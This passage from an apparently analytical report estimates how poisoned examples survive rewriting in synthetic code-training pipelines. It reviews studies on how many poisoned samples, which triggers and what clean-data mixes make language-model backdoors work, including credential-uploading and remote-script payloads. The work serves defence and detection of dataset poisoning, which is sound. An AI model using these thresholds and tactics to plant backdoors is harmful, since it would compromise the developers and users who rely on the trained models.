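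The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that none has occurred, because nobody seems to have audited the main synthetic datasets and a planted vulnerability looks like an ordinary mistake. An investigator who found one would also struggle to trace it. He et al. list provenance, the record of where data came from, as an open research need. These records are unreliable even before rewriting begins. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 11 percent of the files in the smaller Stack release had been copied between projects, and that for 62 percent of those copies the dataset named a different original project than they did. A rewriter then changes the names, comments and layout that might have helped identify the author.

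## How many poisoned examples remain and whether they are enough

No one appears to have published what share of poisoned examples survives in a pipeline that makes code data. Arithmetic can still show how much poison would reach the final dataset at different survival rates, and how much that amount depends on which rounds a developer keeps. Experiments have given different answers about how many surviving examples it takes to plant a backdoor.

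### Counting the survivors

Suppose a pipeline starts with N seeds, P of them poisoned. In each round, the rewriter makes m derived examples from every example in the previous round, and a share r of those with a poisoned parent keep the payload. The newest examples after k rounds are then:

poisoned examples = P × (m × r)ᵏ

all examples = N × mᵏ

poisoned share = (P / N) × rᵏ

The number of poisoned examples grows if m × r is above 1, where m is the number of derived examples per parent and r is the retention rate. At a retention rate of 0.53, two derived examples per parent are enough, and at 0.14 it takes eight. The poisoned share does not depend on m, because clean parents also produce m examples each, and it falls whenever r is below 1. The number of poisoned examples can therefore rise in every round while their share falls.

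Suppose a developer starts with 20,000 seed examples, about the size of Code Alpaca, and 100 of them (0.5 percent) are poisoned. The rewriter makes one new example from each seed, then does the same with the new examples in two more rounds. If the developer keeps the seeds and all the rewrites, as Luo and colleagues did for WizardCoder, the final set has 80,000 examples.

| Retention rate | Poisoned in round 1 | Poisoned in round 2 | Poisoned in round 3 | Total with seeds | Share of all 80,000 |
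|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 14 | 2 | 0.3 | 116 | 0.15% |
| 0.53 | 53 | 28 | 15 | 196 | 0.25% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 81 | 73 | 344 | 0.43% |

If the developer keeps only round 3, the last round, the set of 20,000 contains an average of 0.3, 15 or 73 poisoned examples, depending on the rate. An average of 0.3 means about a one in four chance that any poisoned example is left. At the lowest rate, 100 of the 116 poisoned examples are seeds, so leaving out the seeds would remove more poison than any further rewriting.

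The rates of 0.14 and 0.53 come from the tool-writing agents that Wu and colleagues studied, so they illustrate retention in data pipelines but don't measure it. The 0.14 is an estimate for a plain malicious payload, and the 0.53 is for a payload inside a pattern designed to be copied. The rate of 0.9 is an assumption about a rewriter that stays close to the original code. In Evol-Instruct, a payload in the seed's answer has a retention rate near zero, so only the 100 original seeds would still carry it.

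The calculation also assumes that every poisoned example has the same chance of surviving each round, which is unlikely. Suppose 53 of the 100 seeds have the flaw in code that the rewriter must preserve, so they always keep it, while the other 47 have it in the answer and lose it in the first round. The retention rate in the first round is still 0.53, but the third round contains 53 poisoned examples instead of 15, and the total is 259 instead of 196. A developer who extrapolated from the first round would underestimate the poison that remains.

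When the payload is vulnerable code, the count must also include flaws that the rewriter introduces. If the rewriter put weak cryptography into only 1 in 200 clean examples, it would add about 100 flawed examples per round. That is more than the poisoned seeds would contribute over all three rounds at a retention rate of 0.53.

### Whether the count or the share decides

Hossen and colleagues made code models write malicious code by including 162 poisoned examples in their training data, 1 percent of the total. At a retention rate of 0.53, the pipeline above leaves 196 poisoned examples, which is more than 162 but only 0.25 percent of the data. The attack probably survives if learning a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples, but may not if it depends on their share of the data.

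The best evidence on how many poisoned examples are enough comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training data.

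In those runs, the amount of data mostly grew with the size of the model. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. The fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by using the same model throughout. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 to answer in German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the success rate passed 80 percent with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. According to formulas they fitted to these results and to a similar experiment on Llama 3.1, a dataset 100 times larger needs only 11 to 17 percent more poisoned examples for the same success rate.

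By that standard, all three totals in the table are large enough. If the developer keeps only the last round, the 15 examples left at a retention rate of 0.53 are too few, and the 73 left at 0.9 are borderline.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the developer trains. It rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, to a sixteenth of its original value. When all the poison came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate of the Llama attack to nearly zero. In two-stage training, such as that of the stronger Magicoder models, poison in the first stage might therefore fade during the second. If the developer instead shuffles all the data into a single training set, as in the WizardCoder mix, no clean stage would follow to weaken the poison.

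### Payloads that take more examples

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours to learn. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested another, replying "Sure" after a trigger. Models did so almost every time when 20 to 50 of the 1,000 to 10,000 training examples were poisoned.

Payloads closer to code have needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to do its normal work but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. None of the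 totals in the table comes near that.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that adding clean data gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their runs do show that poisoning can fail even when the poisoned share is high. But they never used more than 3,181 benign examples, so at least 19 percent of the data was poisoned in every run where the poisoning worked. The experiment can't show what 1,000 poisoned examples would do among 80,000 examples.

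Near the threshold, whether the backdoor worked depended largely on chance. At one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor fired on 23 to 99.7 percent of triggered requests, depending on the run. A fixed minimum number of poisoned examples is therefore only a rough guide.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned a model's pretraining data to make it produce a command that downloads and runs a remote script. They then turned the model into a command-line agent with three stages of clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make a model output gibberish, the agent produced the command on 1.4 percent of triggered prompts when given 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many poisoned documents, the rate was 20 percent.

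The payload is not the only possible reason for this weak result, because Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor without any later training. Hu and colleagues also kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The outcome also depended heavily on the trigger. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.7 percent when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, compared with 10.5 percent for a rare string.

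### A result that points to the share

In contrast, *Phantom Transfer* found that the strength of the planted bias varied with the share of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned examples. A model trained on 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones named the target about as often as one trained on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

This may not contradict Souly and colleagues, because the basic attack in *Phantom Transfer* has no trigger. Every clean answer therefore trains the model against the bias, and the poisoned examples have to outweigh all the clean ones. A rare trigger phrase appears in hardly any clean examples, so adding more clean data does little to counter a backdoor that uses one. If this explanation is right, the backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger, provided there are enough of them for the model to learn from.

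A semantic trigger lies between these extremes, since clean seeds can be about the same subject. If the 100 poisoned seeds are the only ones about file encryption, and all their descendants stay on that subject, the final set contains 400 encryption examples. At the three retention rates, 29, 49 or 86 percent of these use ECB mode, though the ECB examples make up less than half a percent of the whole dataset. A model that closely imitated its data might use ECB in encryption functions about as often as the encryption examples do. Adding 400 encryption examples with sound code would halve these percentages.

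If the effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned examples within a subject, a narrow subject would be easier to poison than the overall share suggests. Adding clean examples on that subject should also help more than adding clean data in general.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the studies described so far, clean data either weakened the poison or made no difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which it made the poison stronger. They told the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 to answer only in German, then gave it prompts in which a user with a particular name asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter kept only plain lists of integers, so the data contained no German words. After fine-tuning on 5,000 of these lists, a fresh copy of the model never answered in German.

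The training data also included 100,000 number lists that the original model had written, without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. A model trained on this mixture answered ordinary questions in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it contained another name or no name.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. A model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture took, never answered in German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German answers was at most 4 percent. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent. The model can learn the behaviour this way only if the poisoned prompts have a feature that the clean ones lack.

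The exact size of the effect is less certain. The 72 percent comes from three training runs with 50 answers each. With a different mixture, the rate fell from 58.7 to 36.7 percent when the experiment was repeated.

The effect also occurs when the poison is visible in the text. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer requests from the trigger name with obsolete bird names. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised the share of answers in the manner of a 19th-century writer from 8.1 to 71.9 percent for prompts with the trigger name. The true increase is probably smaller, because they used a lenient judge model, and only 55.5 percent of a sample of the answers it counted had a coherent 19th-century persona.

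### Why contrast would help

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression model that has two inputs, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so either could explain the answers in German. Training favours small changes to the model, and because the task is a much stronger feature than one name, the smallest change links German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the model doesn't answer them in German. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which rules out that link and leaves only the link between German and the name.

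The model predicts the share L of the trait that appears on ordinary questions with the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c / nₚ + c / (a + q × n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and a is much smaller than c. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With these values, L is about 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 76 percent when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added.

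L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c / nₚ), however much clean data there is. For 196 poisoned examples, this limit is about 12 percent. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, the model learned to answer in German from about 500 poisoned lists but not from 400. It also seemed to matter that each training batch (the examples the model processes in one step) had roughly one poisoned example. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean ones beyond that point lowered the rate again.

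The formula doesn't account for batches, and it can't explain why another model, Gemma 3, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Its constants would have to be measured again for any other task, so it is best read as an explanation of why contrast might matter.

### Whether a pipeline could supply the contrast

Rewriting could produce this kind of contrast by accident. If the rewriter removes both the trigger and the payload from some descendants of a poisoned seed and leaves others intact, the cleaned examples have the same task and format as the poison but lack its trigger. Clean data of this type had the strongest effect in the experiments. The cleaned examples might therefore make the remaining poison more effective, which a count of surviving payloads would not show. Nobody has tested this on code.

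A strong effect is unlikely in the worked example because so few poisoned examples remain. The 196 in 80,000 are well below 500 in total, and they average about 0.3 per batch at the batch size of 128 that Clarke and colleagues used for the number lists. However, those figures apply to a trait that is invisible in the data. A visible payload may need fewer examples, as the 162 in Hossen and colleagues' work suggest.

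The rest of the dataset may also supply enough contrast already. At a retention rate of 0.53, rewriting yields 204 cleaned descendants, compared with 79,600 examples from clean seeds. In the formula, the clean-seed examples provide more contrast than the descendants unless their similarity q is below about 0.3 percent. Code Alpaca examples supplied a little contrast in one experiment, where the poisoned answers gamed the criterion for judging a task. The share of misaligned answers under the trigger was 6.7 percent with the poison alone, 8.8 percent with Code Alpaca added, and 15.7 percent with clean answers to closely matching tasks. The cleaned descendants would therefore matter most when the poisoned seeds are unlike everything else in the dataset.

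The number-list experiment also differs from a code backdoor in how the model is used after training. The model trained on lists of numbers but was tested on other questions, so a habit linked to the training task did not show up in the answers. People use a code model for the same kind of task it trained on, so a payload linked to programming in general would appear in ordinary answers, even without clean data to bring it out.

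Two other experiments by Clarke and colleagues fit this. In the first, the trigger patch made an image classifier almost always misread the kinds of digits that had been poisoned in training, with or without clean data. Clean data made a large difference only for the other digits. In the second, a model trained on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, with no trigger and no clean data, gave misaligned answers 19 to 25 percent of the time. With 6,000 such examples marked by a meaningless tag and 30,000 clean ones added, the rate was 39 to 44 percent for prompts with the tag and at most 3.6 percent for prompts without it.

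So in code, cleaned descendants would probably hide a backdoor more than strengthen it. The runs by Pallakonda and colleagues support this for a malicious command. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models produced the command on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples did outnumber the benign ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. The benign examples in that study were exact copies of the poisoned conversations, apart from the year and the added command. A rewriter that cleaned some copies of a seed and missed others would produce similar pairs that matched less closely.

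A developer who tests a suspect batch of derived examples by training a small model on it should therefore also train one on the batch mixed with the rest of the data. In the number-list experiment, the batch alone would have passed with a rate of 0 percent. With a code payload, the batch alone might visibly fail, while the mixed dataset produced a model that looked clean until someone used the trigger.
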